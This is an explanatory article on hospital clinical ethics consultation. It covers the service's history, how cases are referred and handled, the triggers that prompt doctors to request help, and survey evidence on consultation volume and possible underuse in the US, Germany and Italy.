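# When clinicians refer cases to ethics consultation, and why they often do not

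## What is an ethics consultation, and how does a case reach one?

An ethics consultation is advice from a trained person, team or committee on a conflict or uncertainty about values in the care of one patient. A doctor, nurse or relative who is unsure whether it is right to keep treating a patient can ask the hospital's ethics consultation service, much as a doctor who is unsure about a heart rhythm asks a cardiologist. The request might concern life support that the family wants and the team thinks useless, or a refusal of treatment when the patient will probably die without it. The medical facts are often disputed, but more facts alone would not settle such cases, because they also depend on what matters and to whom.

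About 86% of general hospitals in the United States have an ethics consultation service, according to *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021), which drew a random sample of 600 hospitals in 2017–2018 and got answers from 462. The typical service handles about three cases a year.

Other hospital bodies do similar work. Institutional review boards review research on human subjects under federal regulations that specify what they must check. Palliative care teams manage pain and plan care, mostly for patients with a limited life expectancy. Celie and Prager explain in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, a 2016 themed issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics, that an ethics committee takes cases from all areas of medicine and that no federal law requires a hospital to have one. Most ethics committees also teach staff and help write hospital policy.

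### How hospitals came to have them

*Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) begins its account in Seattle in 1962. Belding Scribner, a physician at Swedish Hospital, had found a way to connect the same patient to a dialysis machine repeatedly, but he had only 17 outpatient places and far more candidates. Medical criteria could rule out a few candidates but could not rank the rest, so choosing among them was a question of values. Scribner handed the choice to a committee that included a minister, a housewife, a lawyer, a banker and a surgeon. The committee made the decisions itself rather than advising, and its members weighed age, income, marital status and "future potential". It became known as the God Committee after the press covered it.

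The legal history starts with Karen Quinlan, who was 21 when friends found her unconscious in April 1975. She never woke. When her parents asked the hospital to take her off the respirator, her doctors refused. Aulisio reports that they regarded it as euthanasia, while Annas and Grodin (2016), in *Hospital Ethics Committees, Consultants, and Courts*, stress the fear of a lawsuit. In *In re Quinlan* (1976), decided on March 31, the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled for the parents on the condition that a hospital ethics committee agree with the doctors that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state". If it agreed, nobody who took part in the withdrawal would be liable.

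That is a medical prediction and hardly an ethical question. New Jersey's version was soon called a "prognosis committee" and included only neurologists and neurosurgeons. No other state's courts gave a committee the power to confer immunity. Hospitals elsewhere took a looser idea from the case, that such conflicts should be settled within the hospital rather than in court.

Ethics committees spread quickly in the US. Aulisio puts the share of hospitals with one at around 1% in the early 1980s, over 60% by the late 1980s and over 90% by the late 1990s, though each figure comes from a different survey. The growth was partly a response to the federal "Baby Doe" rules, which demanded aggressive treatment for most severely impaired newborns. Associations of pediatricians and of hospitals offered committees as an alternative to government investigators. In 1992, the Joint Commission, the private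 body that accredits most American hospitals, began requiring hospitals to have a "mechanism" for considering ethical issues in patient care, which had previously been only a recommendation.

Hoffman and Tarzian call this requirement perhaps the greatest motive hospitals had for setting up committees. But more than half of hospitals already had one before 1992, so the requirement probably had the most effect on those that would not otherwise have set one up. It was also easy to meet. In the version that took effect in August 2023, the Joint Commission's *Requirement for addressing ethical issues* obliges an organization to have a process that lets staff, patients and families address ethical issues "or issues prone to conflict". It does not set a number of cases or a form of service, so a hospital could comply by having a committee that nobody called. Cynthia Barnard, a hospital quality executive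 looking back on thirty years of accreditation visits, said in Relias Media's *The Joint Commission's Updated Ethics Standards Spark Debate* that inspectors usually did not raise ethics.

### From the request to the note in the chart

Hannah Lipman and Tia Powell, two physicians who describe the process in the same 2016 journal issue, say the consultant should use the first conversation with the caller to find out what the ethical question is, who has a stake in the answer, and what the caller hopes to get. The caller may have trouble putting the question into words. Callers also often want something a consultation isn't meant to provide, such as protection from a lawsuit, someone to break bad news for them, or an ally against the family.

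Next the consultant reads the patient's record and talks to the people involved. Lipman and Powell insist that the consultant spend time at the bedside, even when the patient cannot speak, because secondhand impressions are no substitute. Fox and colleagues asked the 340 services that had handled at least one consultation in the past year how they gather information. Of these, 93% often or always examined the patient's record, 91% often or always spoke one-on-one with clinical staff, and 70% did so with patients or relatives, but only 63% often or always saw the patient. Two-thirds of services regularly held group meetings with clinicians, and fewer than half regularly held them with the family.

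A teaching case that Lipman and Powell discuss illustrates the harm this imbalance can do. A woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state for five years is in intensive care after a suspected stroke. Her husband and children want everything done, but her doctors want to move her to comfort care and call in an ethics consultant, hoping to improve communication. The family learns that several of the hospital's physicians sit on the ethics committee and refuses to meet anyone connected with it. It is unclear who told them about the consultation. Lipman and Powell think the process had failed at that point, before anyone had discussed an ethical question.

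When things go better, the consultant states the problem as an explicit question. In the stroke case, the question might be whether prolonging life is an appropriate goal given how little function the patient had before the stroke, or when a team may decline to offer a treatment the family demands. The consultant then tries to help, perhaps by mediating between the parties, explaining hospital policy, or coaching the team on how to talk to the family.

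An ethics consultation usually ends with a recommendation. Averaged across services, consultants recommended one best course of action in 46% of cases, gave a range of acceptable options in 50%, and made no specific recommendation in 4%. They recorded the consultation in the patient's medical record in 81% of cases, with a detailed description or analysis in 52% and a brief note in the rest.

### Committee, small team or single consultant

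When asked which model best described their hospital's ethics consultation service, 65% of respondents chose a small team, 19% an individual consultant and 16% the full ethics committee. Many hospitals use more than one model, and a fifth used all three within a year. The median consultation involved four people. Doctors and nurses each made up a little under a quarter of the people who did consultations, followed by social workers, chaplains and administrators. People whose profession was ethics accounted for 2%.

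Hospital size explains much of the difference. In hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, the full committee handled 27% of consultations, compared with about 8% in hospitals with 400 beds or more, where a single consultant handled over 40%. A committee brings more points of view, but Annas and Grodin observe that it commonly meets once a month, which may be too late for a patient on a ventilator. In practice, one or two representatives of the committee go to the ward. An individual consultant is quickest but puts the most weight on one person's judgment.

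Whatever form the consultation takes, the decision normally remains with the clinician and with the patient or the surrogate, the person who decides for a patient who cannot. Jeremy Simon, an emergency physician and ethics consultant, comments on a fictional case in which an unconscious man reaches the emergency department after an overdose, with a do-not-resuscitate form and a letter defending rational suicide in his pocket. The doctor telephones the director of the ethics committee, who reasons that the doctor may withhold resuscitation. The doctor deliberates for as long as she dares, decides not to put him on a ventilator, and he dies. His daughter arrives later, angry at the doctor, who made the decision, and calls the consultation a "short conversation with someone who knew nothing" about her father. Simon defends acting on the information at hand when the choice is urgent and irreversible.

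Doctors can feel pressure to follow a committee's recommendation even though it is only advice. Annas and Grodin, who work in a large urban hospital, know physicians who find it extremely difficult to depart from one, because they could be sued if the patient did worse. They suspect that this keeps some doctors from requesting a consultation. Their view is based on experience, not on a count of such cases.

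### Who may ask

On paper, anyone involved in a case could request a consultation in every active service that Fox and colleagues surveyed. Only 2.4% of services required permission from the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient's care, and 0.2% required it from the patient or surrogate. More services required that someone be notified before the consultation, with 55.1% requiring notice to the attending and 25.3% to the patient or surrogate. All of these requirements had become less common since the same survey in 1999–2000, when 9% of services required the attending's permission and 76% required that the attending be notified.

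These answers came from the person most active in ethics work at each hospital, and they describe policy, which a nurse there may never have heard of. The percentages exclude hospitals that had no service or whose service had done nothing in the past year. Still, a formal veto by the senior doctor is now so rare that it cannot be the main reason services get few cases.

### Four steps to a referral

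A referral is a request for the ethics consultation service to look at a case. Before making one, someone has to notice something about the case, see it as an ethical question, and judge that the team needs outside help.

A man of about seventy has spent sixteen days on a ventilator after a stroke. He has not been awake enough in that time to make a decision, and the social worker has found no relative or friend, so he is an unrepresented patient (one who cannot decide and has no surrogate). The attending wants to surgically open his windpipe so that he can stay on the ventilator for months. A younger doctor and two nurses think the team is only drawing out his death.

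A night nurse notices that the care plan for an unconscious man changes with whoever is on duty. She could easily have missed this, because staff rotate and each of them sees only a few days of a long stay. Her unease is the trigger for a referral, but it is not yet an ethical question. To most of the team the disagreement looks like one about prognosis, and the neurologist orders another scan. Suppose the scan suggests a one in ten chance that he will wake, with severe disability. Somebody must still judge whether that chance is worth months on a machine to him, which no scan can show.

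The attending sees this too, and thinks the team can settle it at Thursday's meeting. Intensive care staff have such arguments all the time and often settle them well, in which case a consultation would add little. But Thursday passes without a resolution, and the nurse concludes that they need someone from outside. She has to find the ethics service's number and call, and at this hospital the service will first tell the attending about the call.

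She requests an ethics consultation. Two consultants read the record, talk to staff on both sides of the disagreement and visit the patient. They also call a shelter where he used to sleep, and a worker there remembers that he twice walked out of a hospital. In their note, the consultants describe two acceptable options. The team could continue ventilation for two more weeks, watching for signs of recovery that it names in advance, or it could move to comfort care once the hospital has followed its procedure for patients without a surrogate. The attending chooses two more weeks of ventilation.

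The case could have stopped at any of the four steps, and the losses multiply from one step to the next. The table illustrates the arithmetic with invented probabilities; nobody has measured the real ones. Each probability is the chance that a suitable case passes a step, given that it has passed the earlier ones.

| Step | Invented chance of passing | Suitable cases still on course | Share referred if this step alone never failed |
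|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing something | 0.7 | 70% | 24% |
| Seeing an ethical question | 0.6 | 42% | 28% |
| Judging that outside help is needed | 0.5 | 21% | 34% |
| Asking | 0.8 | 17% | 21% |

About 17% of suitable cases reach the service (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.168), although no single step loses more than half of the cases that get to it. Open access rules, hotlines and reassurance to nurses work mainly on the last step. Even if every person who wanted help asked for it, the share would rise only to 21%, because the other 79% of cases had dropped out earlier.

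This calculation treats the team as a single person. If four people went through the steps independently, each at these odds, there would be about a 52% chance that at least one of them would refer the case. Colleagues who join the same rounds and report to the same attending tend to miss the same things, so a real team would fall between the two figures.

A count of referrals cannot show at which step cases drop out. If a ward's staff recognized every ethical question and wanted help with all of them, but dared to ask only one time in six, the service would receive the same 17%.

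## Which cases do clinicians refer?

Clinicians mostly refer cases in which people already disagree, often about a patient who is near death and can no longer take part in the decision. The most direct evidence on what makes a doctor ask comes from *What triggers requests for ethics consultations?* (DuVal, Sartorius and colleagues, 2001), which analyzed telephone interviews from 1999 and 2000. Its hypothesis was that doctors request a consultation because of something concrete, such as a conflict to resolve or a difficult situation to handle, and not because of an ethical puzzle alone.

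### What prompted 190 doctors to ask

The researchers randomly selected 600 physicians from the American Medical Association's list, 200 each from intensive care, cancer and blood medicine, and internal medicine without a named subspecialty. Of the 537 eligible physicians, 344 (64%) completed an interview averaging 26 minutes, and 190 of those interviewed had requested an ethics consultation at some point.

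Interviewers asked the 190 doctors to say in their own words what situation had led to their most recent request and whether anything specific had triggered it. The team drew up categories after reading a random fifth of the answers. Two researchers each sorted all the answers independently, and three discussed the disagreements until they reached a consensus.

About a third of the doctors had wanted help resolving a conflict. One said, "we couldn't agree, it came to a standoff". Another 10% wanted help with a difficult patient or relative, and almost 9% named a feeling, such as fear, frustration or discomfort at a patient's suffering. One doctor in this last group had seen a man on a ventilator in intensive care, thought it cruel, and wanted to ignore his wife's wish to continue.

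Calmer reasons were less common. Needing to make a clinical decision or plan care accounted for 13.1% of answers, and legal or regulatory reasons for 7.9%. A few doctors wanted help with communication (3.7%) or worried that something was unfair (2.1%). Only about eight doctors (4.2%) wanted help thinking through the ethical issues. Two doctors (1.1%) asked for a consultation because they expected trouble.

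DuVal and colleagues then grouped conflict, difficult families and emotional triggers together, and reported that this group made up 57% of cases and everything else 43%. These figures are based on 177 doctors, while the percentages above for single triggers are consistent with a base of all 190. The researchers left out answers they could not interpret, cases the doctor could not recall, requests that someone else had made, and one answer that belonged in both groups. Out of all 190, the first group would account for about 53%.

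The 43% is a loose figure. The calmer reasons listed above add up to about 61 doctors, but 43% of 177 is 76. Most of the difference is probably twelve doctors who, when asked for a trigger, only referred back to the dilemma they had already described. The researchers called the 43% "process-oriented, cognitively based or introspective", but the twelve doctors' answers give little support for that description.

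### Does a puzzle alone prompt a request?

The hypothesis is about what doctors do when they meet an ethical puzzle, but the interviews were about requests and what had caused them. Suppose the doctors in a hospital meet 10 pure puzzles and 200 conflicts a year, and refer half of the puzzles but only a quarter of the conflicts. Puzzles would then prompt 5 of the 55 requests, about 9%, even though doctors were twice as likely to refer a puzzle as a conflict. A small share of requests is therefore weak evidence by itself about how often doctors refer the puzzles they meet.

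The dilemmas that doctors meet but do not refer would be better evidence. About 90% of the 344 doctors could describe a recent ethical dilemma, but only 55% had ever requested a consultation. The NIH Clinical Center's summary of the survey lists justice among the dilemmas these doctors most commonly reported, along with end-of-life decisions and patient autonomy. Justice was one of the less common subjects of consultation requests, where it mostly concerned access to care. So for justice, at least, doctors saw problems that they did not refer. They may have had a good reason, since an ethics consultant usually cannot get a patient insured.

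The wording of the question about triggers probably lowered the count of requests prompted purely by an ethical puzzle. A doctor who has just described a dilemma and is then asked about "something specific" will tend to look for an event. The twelve who referred back to the dilemma may have meant that it was the trigger. The coding also lowered the count. One doctor recalled having to decide whether "you could legally and ethically take this patient's kidneys", which is plainly an ethical question, but the researchers coded it as planning care. Adding all of planning care, the worries about fairness and the twelve references back to the dilemma to the original 4.2% brings the total to about 26% of requests. Even this generous count is only half the share that conflict and distress account for.

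Memory may have biased the results in the same direction. The question set no time limit, so the most recent request could have been years old, and an angry family is easier to remember than a discussion of principles. The doctors also knew how each case had ended, and could have mistaken a later quarrel for their reason for calling. DuVal and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare the answers with what the doctors had done.

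Masilla, Corsano and colleagues (2026), in *The VALUE Study*, tried to limit this problem by interviewing only people who had dealt with the ethics service in the previous two years. They spoke to 28 professionals at the Gemelli hospital in Rome. Whether treatment was proportionate to its likely benefit came up in 68% of interviews, as did communication with the family. One interviewee had wanted help "focusing on the right level of intervention". Emotional support came up in 71%, but interviewees generally described it as an effect of the consultation, not their reason for requesting one. Conflict was less prominent in these results than in the American survey. However, the interviewers had asked about many of these topics directly, and the researchers warn that this raised some of the frequencies.

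The choice of doctors also matters. In the American study, intensive care specialists made up about 2% of the physicians on the sampling lists but 35% of those interviewed, while general internists made up 92% of the lists and 28% of those interviewed. The researchers report only simple frequencies and do not mention weighting the answers to correct for this. Intensive care doctors meet more dying patients and frightened relatives, so conflict is probably less prominent in general internists' requests. The sample also contained no surgeons or nurses, and *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, a survey of staff in San Diego, found that reasons for requesting consultation differed by profession.

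DuVal and colleagues also looked for characteristics that made a doctor more likely to call because of conflict or distress. None was statistically significant on its own. When they combined the four that came closest in one model, white doctors had about a third of the odds of other doctors, and doctors trained entirely in the US had 2.3 times the odds of those trained elsewhere. They are cautious about the ethnicity result because the sample included few minority doctors. Selecting the most promising variables and then testing them on the same data also tends to produce findings that do not hold up elsewhere.

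### What the records of consultations contain

Hospitals have also reviewed their ethics consultants' notes, usually covering every consultation over several years. These case series don't depend on a doctor's memory, but they mostly record what the consultant thought the case was about, which may differ from why someone requested the consultation.

The largest detailed comparison is *Ethics Consultation in Surgical Specialties* (Meredyth, Fins and de Melo-Martin, 2021). It reviewed 548 consultations for adult patients at a New York teaching hospital between 2013 and 2018, 135 from surgical services and 413 from non-surgical ones. Each consultation was assigned up to two ethical issues and two features of context. The three most common issues were the same in both groups: decisions by a surrogate (about 40% of consultations), the goals of care (a little over a third), and a patient's refusal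 of or objection to treatment (just over a quarter).

Surgical teams called about withholding or withdrawing life support in 17.8% of their consultations, compared with 5.1% for other teams. They called about discharge in 5.2%, compared with 16.9% for other teams. In one surgical case, a patient was still on a ventilator two days after a heart or chest operation, and the surrogate asked the team to remove it because the patient would never have wanted to be on it that long. The surgeon thought the request was premature. Meredyth and colleagues connect such cases to surgical "buy-in", the belief that a patient who agrees to a major operation has also agreed to the intensive care that may follow. They add that hospitals report deaths within 30 days of surgery, which may make surgeons more reluctant to stop life support early.

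Children's hospitals see a similar range of problems. *Specific Trends in Pediatric Ethical Decision-Making* (Bosompim, Aultman and Pope, 2024) reviewed all 74 consultations at Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio from 2001 to mid-2019. Of these, 43 raised questions about decision-making capacity, 38 about refusing or forgoing life-sustaining treatment, and 36 about the child's assent or the parents' decision. Physicians requested 58 of the 74.

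More recent counts show a similar pattern. The University of Rochester Medical Center's *Clinical Bioethics Program Newsletter* (2025) lists 278 entries under 23 reasons for consultation, without giving the period they cover. The most common reasons are surrogate decision-making (41) and the patient's capacity and authority to decide (38). *The role of ethics consultants in healthcare* reports that 10 of 35 cases in Lleida, Spain, between 2019 and mid-2024 concerned a refusal of treatment and 8 concerned limiting treatment.

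Estimates of how many referred cases involve a conflict vary much more. A 559-bed American academic hospital reviewed 156 formal consultations from 2008 to 2013 and found that its consultants had addressed a conflict in only 24% of them. Their most common role by far was clarifying the issues, options or facts, which they did in 80%. The table compares the figures.

| Source | Who described the case | Base | Share with conflict |
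|---|---|---|---|
| DuVal and colleagues | The doctor who requested the consultation | 177 answers | 57%, including difficult families and distress |
| Bosompim and colleagues | Researchers reading consultation forms | 74 consultations | 47% or 53% between the team and the family |
| Meredyth and colleagues | A researcher reading consultants' notes | 548 consultations | At most 36%, between any parties |
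| Academic hospital, 2008–2013 | Researchers reading consultants' reports | 156 consultations | 24% in which the consultant addressed a conflict |

Akron has two figures because the published table gives 39 conflicts between team and family while the text gives 35. The New York figure is the sum of all 200 recorded conflicts, so it is too high if some consultations involved two. It could also be too low, because the limit of two features per case may have excluded some conflicts.

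Much of this spread probably comes from who describes the case. A doctor who calls because a daughter shouts at the staff may report a conflict, while the consultant who reads the record and meets the daughter may write "surrogate decision-making". Both descriptions can be correct. Rochester's list has no category for conflict, so a dispute there would have to go under communication, surrogate decisions or "other". Its category for moral distress, with 23 entries, describes the state of the clinician who calls rather than the question in the case.

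The cases clinicians refer also depend on the setting. In a survey for *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams*, 44% of the teams that answered said that limiting treatment frequently led to a consultation, while 22% said the same of conflict between relatives and the team. These teams talk with relatives about dying every day and may need less help with these conflicts.

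A count of topics is also a poor guide to what clinicians find difficult. Benjamin Krohmal, a hospital ethics director interviewed in *Ethics Consult Trends Reveal the Best Targets for Education* (Kusterbeck, 2025), points out that many requests about one issue may mean that it confuses clinicians, or that they know a lot about it and notice it readily. If ethicists give a talk on the use of restraints, requests about restraints go up. Krohmal's service considered tracking its topics systematically but decided the time was better used for consultations and teaching.

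### Cases that no dispute brings forward

If clinicians request ethics consultation only when there is conflict, they will miss cases where everyone agrees on the wrong decision. Suppose a woman of 82 is admitted with kidney failure and is too confused to make decisions. Three years ago she signed a document refusing dialysis, but it is in an old part of her record. Her son wants her to live, the kidney specialist thinks dialysis is reasonable, and the nurses see nothing unusual, so she starts dialysis. Nobody requests a consultation because nobody is angry or distressed, and the patient, who would have objected, can't speak for herself.

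Hilary Mabel, a healthcare ethicist at Emory University, described a real case to Kusterbeck in which a patient's chosen agent tried to override the wishes in the patient's advance directive. The team called her in, though fairly late. If the team had gone along with the agent, there would have been no dispute, and they might not have called her.

Consent problems can also go unreported, because a patient who signs a form without understanding it usually has no complaint at the time. *Informed consent challenges* (Habib, Naranjo and Langerman, 2025) classified 4,127 ethics consultations at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found that only 3.3% concerned consent. This doesn't show how often consent goes wrong, but it would be surprising if consent made up so small a share of the ethical problems in a large hospital.

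Questions about scarce resources and privacy hardly appear in the records either. Among 521 Polish physicians surveyed for *Tough Clinical Decisions*, 25% said that rationing resources had led them to a hard decision, and 24% said the same of uncertainty about confidentiality. Of the 548 consultations in the New York series, one concerned resource allocation and five concerned confidentiality. The comparison is rough, because the Polish doctors could choose as many circumstances as they liked and work in a different health system, but the gap is large. When a doctor gives the last intensive care bed to one patient, the person who loses out is often on another ward and never learns that there was a choice, which may partly explain the gap for rationing.

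Disagreements among staff are also rare in the records. Meredyth and colleagues found two in 548 consultations, and Bosompim and colleagues found one between a treating team and a specialist in 74. Hospital staff certainly disagree more often than that. They may settle these disagreements themselves, or the consultant may record them as questions about the goals of care. Some services also exclude these cases. Of eight Swedish respondents who described their ethics support for *Case-Based Clinical Ethics Support*, seven had criteria for excluding cases. Most excluded conflicts among personnel, and a majority excluded situations that were merely distressing.

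Clinicians sometimes refer cases that involve no conflict. About 9% of the New York consultations concerned unrepresented patients, who have no relative to argue with the team. One of the American doctors had called because there was no family member present and "we wanted someone else with that decision". Teams readily notice the problem in these cases because they need someone's consent and find nobody who can give it. The woman on dialysis has a son who will sign, so her team does not run into this problem.

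Nobody knows how many cases like hers there are. No case series can include them, since a series begins with a request.

### Why requests come late

In New York, the typical patient had been in the hospital for 10 or 11 days before the ethics consultation, and about a quarter had been there for more than three weeks. At the academic hospital that reviewed its consultations from 2008 to 2013, staff cancelled 31 requests, about 15% of the total, because the patient died or went home before the consultant could respond. This happened even though consultants usually responded within an hour or two.

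In Relias Media's *Did ethics consults occur too late?*, David Fleming, who directs the Center for Health Ethics at the University of Missouri, says that conflict near the end of life is by far the most common reason for consultation. He describes how such conflicts develop over time. A patient may arrive able to talk and expected to recover, then get worse and need sedation and a ventilator. The doctors turn to her husband, but they lose hope before he does. Someone thinks of the ethics service only after a second family meeting goes badly. By then the patient can no longer say what she would want, though a consultant could have asked her a week earlier.

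Fleming writes that clinicians fail to call when they need to mainly because they do not recognize an ethical conflict or because they find calling too cumbersome or uncomfortable. This is one ethicist's experience, and he doesn't offer data on how common each reason is.

A long stay before the consultation doesn't prove that clinicians delayed, however. If the family and the doctors first disagreed on day nine, a consultation on day ten was prompt. The series described here don't report when the ethical question first arose, so we can't tell from them whether the request was late or the problem developed late. It can also be hard to decide when a question arose. For the patient on the ventilator after surgery, the dispute began on the second day after the operation, but the question of how long the patient would accept a ventilator existed before the operation. Meredyth and colleagues cite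 recordings of conversations before high-risk surgery in which surgeons and patients rarely discussed prolonged life support.

Clinicians can request ethics consultation early when a decision has a deadline. Researchers at the University of Michigan reviewed 170 consultations involving surgical teams between 2014 and 2024, and Kusterbeck reports that most took place before surgery. Some surgeons had doubts about whether surgery could achieve what the patient or family wanted. The team has to settle such doubts before the date of a planned operation, whereas a patient can remain on a ventilator for weeks without anyone having to decide again whether to continue.

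DuVal and colleagues recommend involving ethicists early in difficult cases, because conflicts are hard to resolve once they develop. This is plausible, but many disagreements between families and doctors fade after a few days and another conversation, so a team that called at the first sign of strain would also call about many cases it could have settled alone. Waiting for an open conflict avoids those calls, but it means that help reaches some patients too late. Only two of the 190 doctors had called because they expected trouble, so the survey can't show whether early calls are worthwhile.

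## How often do clinicians refer cases, and is it too seldom?

Clinicians in most American hospitals refer only a few cases a year. That is too few only if other patients would have benefited from a consultation, and those patients are much harder to count than referrals.

### The national count

Fox and colleagues drew their sample from the 4,687 general hospitals in the American Hospital Association's 2016 survey. Half of these have fewer than 100 beds, so the researchers oversampled large hospitals, then weighted the answers to match hospitals nationwide. The 372 hospitals that had an ethics consultation service and answered the main questionnaire reported how many consultations about specific, current patients the service had performed in the past year.

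The median of three consultations had not changed since 1999–2000. The mean was 17.1 because a few services were very busy, with the busiest reporting 750. Two-thirds of services had performed six or fewer, including 14% that had performed none, while 7% had performed more than 60. Volume rose steeply with hospital size.

| Beds | Median cases, 2000 | Median cases, 2018 | Mean cases, 2018 | Services with no case, 2018 |
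|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 27.3% |
| 100–199 | 3 | 4 | 15.8 | 7.1% |
| 200–299 | 6 | 6 | 16.7 | 3.1% |
| 300–399 | 10 | 14 | 27.5 | 0% |
| 400–499 | 12 | 26.5 | 65.0 | 0% |
| 500 or more | 15 | 32 | 74.5 | 0% |

Only 55% of the smallest hospitals handled any cases that year, and about a quarter had no service. The median number of cases was 41 in major teaching hospitals and 2 in non-teaching hospitals.

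Nationally, the researchers estimate about 68,000 consultations a year, up 94% from 35,000 in 2000. Multiplying the mean number of consultations in each hospital size group by the group's number of ethics services gives almost exactly the same total. By this calculation, the 10% of general hospitals with 400 beds or more perform about 48% of consultations, while the half with fewer than 100 beds perform under 5%. The median of three describes a typical hospital, but most patients who get a consultation are in a hospital that does many more.

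Some of the growth in consultations since 2000 must have come from smaller hospitals, although Fox and colleagues attribute almost all of it to the two largest size groups. Those two groups performed about 32,600 consultations in 2018, and the national total rose by 33,000, so they could account for nearly all the growth only if they had performed almost none in 2000, when their medians were 12 and 15. Among hospitals with 100 to 199 beds, a mean of 15.8 and a median of 4 suggest that a few services became busy while most did not. However, only 59 hospitals of that size answered the main questionnaire, so a couple of unusual ones could have raised the mean.

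All these counts probably come from memory. The response rate was also lower than in 2000 (77% against 87%), and some of the wording had changed. A doubling is too large for these problems to explain, but the difference between medians of 3 and 4 could easily be noise.

### Germany and Italy

Clinicians in other countries also make few requests. For *Utilization and Evaluation of Ethics Consultation Services in Neonatal Intensive Care* (2024), Göbert, von Blanckenburg and colleagues sent a questionnaire in 2020 to all but one of Germany's 213 perinatal centers, which care for high-risk pregnancies and newborns. The heads of 81 children's departments replied, and 74 of them had an ethics consultation service. Forty used it rarely, which the questionnaire defined as every four to six months, 19 used it occasionally, and 12 never did. Two or three requests a year is low for a department that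 often has to decide whether to keep an extremely premature baby alive, but it is close to what a typical American service gets from a whole hospital.

The German palliative care teams surveyed for *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams* in 2021 reported similar numbers. About a third of the 277 outpatient teams and hospices did not use ethics consultation, and most of those that did had fewer than five consultations a year. They rated the usefulness of consultation at about 8.5 out of 10, but their own need for it at just over 5. A team can find consultation useful but seldom need it, so high usefulness ratings are weak evidence that teams should use it more.

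Italian numbers are lower still. De Panfilis, Merlo and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical ethics consultation among Italian ethics committee*, got answers from 71 of the country's 95 ethics committees, of which 48 offered consultation. In 2016, 25 of the 48 received no requests, and 14 received one or two. Each committee covers about 13 clinical centers on average, so requests per hospital are very rare. But these committees mainly review drug trials, so doctors may not think of them when a patient's care raises an ethical problem. Some regions also have separate bodies for clinical ethics, and this count would miss their cases.

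### How many cases needed a consultation?

Underuse means fewer consultations than cases that would benefit from one. To show underuse, researchers have to estimate need without relying on requests for consultation.

The simplest way to judge whether clinicians refer too seldom is to ask them how often they meet ethical dilemmas. *A National Survey of U.S. Internists' Experiences with Ethical Dilemmas* (DuVal, Clarridge and colleagues, 2004) reports answers from the doctors interviewed for the survey of triggers. In the previous two years, general internists had taken part in an average of 1.4 ethics consultations, oncologists in 1.3 and intensive care specialists in 4.1. Consultation was not available at the main workplace of 19% of the doctors, and those with the least ethics training had the least access.

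Doctors face ethical dilemmas far more often than they request consultations. In *The first nationwide study on facing and solving ethical dilemmas*, which covered 14 Slovenian hospitals, 90.8% of physicians faced them often or very often. In the San Diego survey reported in *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, 92% of physicians had faced a dilemma and 51% had ever requested a consultation, although only one in ten of the physicians invited had replied. But these surveys don't show how many of the dilemmas needed a consultation, and a doctor who resolves them sensibly with the patient is not underusing the service.

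For *Evaluating the Inpatient Pediatric Ethical Consultation Service*, Watt, Kirschen and Friedlander (2018) invited about 3,500 staff at one children's hospital to log, anonymously online, any ethical issue they encountered between November 2013 and January 2014. Sixty-three people logged an issue, and 81% of them reported distress. The hospital documented five ethics consultations in the same three months. Watt and colleagues conclude that staff underuse the service.

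The ratio of 63 to 5 is hard to interpret. Several people may have logged the same patient, which would exaggerate the gap. But more than 98% of the staff logged nothing, and some of them surely had concerns too. Nineteen of the 63 reports were about everyday workplace problems or professional conduct, and another seven were about the allocation of resources. Friedlander told Relias Media, for *Number of Ethics Consults Could Be Tip of Iceberg*, that an ethics consultant could have acted as an intermediary where doctors and nurses did not get along. Some ethics services refuse such cases, so whether these reports count as unmet need depends on what the service is for. Without the workplace and resource reports, 37 are left, still many more than five.

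Another approach is to choose a group of patients whose care nearly always involves hard choices and count how many got a consultation. Boss, Falck and colleagues (2018), in *Low prevalence of palliative care and ethics consultations for children*, did this for 385 children with chronic critical illness in six academic hospitals. According to Relias Media's *Too Few Ethics Consults for Children With Chronic Critical Illness*, 12% had a palliative care consultation and under 1% (at most three children) had an ethics consultation. All six hospitals had an ethics committee. Falck calls ethics the "most significantly underutilized resource" in the study.

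This is better evidence than a survey of staff, because it doesn't depend on who chose to answer. But it relies on the assumption that a child with a long and complicated illness needs an ethicist, and many of these families may have agreed with the doctors throughout. Palliative care teams also discuss the goals of treatment with families, so some of the 12% may already have had the conversation that an ethics consultant would have started. The other 88% had neither service, and the figures don't show what their doctors discussed with them.

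In the most direct attempt to measure need, two hospitalists (doctors who specialize in the care of hospital patients) joined their colleagues' morning rounds between September 2017 and May 2018 and noted ethical issues themselves, according to Relias Media. These trained observers found 113 issues in 77 of 270 patients, or about 29%. Clinicians had requested five formal consultations for the 270 patients, so under 2% had one.

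Even from this study, we can't tell how large the underuse was. If all five consultations were for patients among the 77, then 72 patients had an issue and no consultation. If the teams handled 65 of those cases well, the other seven patients would have benefited from a consultation, and the service saw 5 of the 12 who would have benefited (42%). If the teams handled only 30 well, the service saw 5 of 47 (11%). Both splits are invented, and both fit the observers' count. To choose between them, we would need to know what happened to the 72 patients.

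### Hospitals with more ethics staff do more consultations

In *Determinants of Consultation Volume*, a second paper from the national survey, Fox and colleagues used multiple linear regression to find what best predicts the number of consultations in a hospital. This method estimates how volume changes with one characteristic among hospitals that are alike in the others. Bigger, academic and urban hospitals performed more consultations, but mainly because their ethics staffing was different. The number of full-time staff in the ethics program mattered most, followed by two other staffing measures, which were the share of consultations that one person performed alone and whether the survey respondent's main role contained the word "ethics".

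Fox and colleagues conclude that ethics consultation is supply-sensitive care, meaning that its volume depends more on the staff available to provide it than on patients' measured need. Suppose two towns have the same amount of heart disease, but one has twice as many cardiologists. People in that town will probably see a cardiologist more often, because appointments are easier to get and each doctor has more time for follow-up visits. We can't tell from this difference which town has the right number of visits. For the same reason, Fox and colleagues say that the best level of ethics consultation is unknown.

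This could also happen in ethics. A full-time ethicist teaches, comes to rounds and returns calls the same day, so clinicians know whom to call and notice more reasons to call. A committee of volunteers with other jobs is less visible. In a small example of the same effect, requests about restraints rose after ethicists gave a talk on them.

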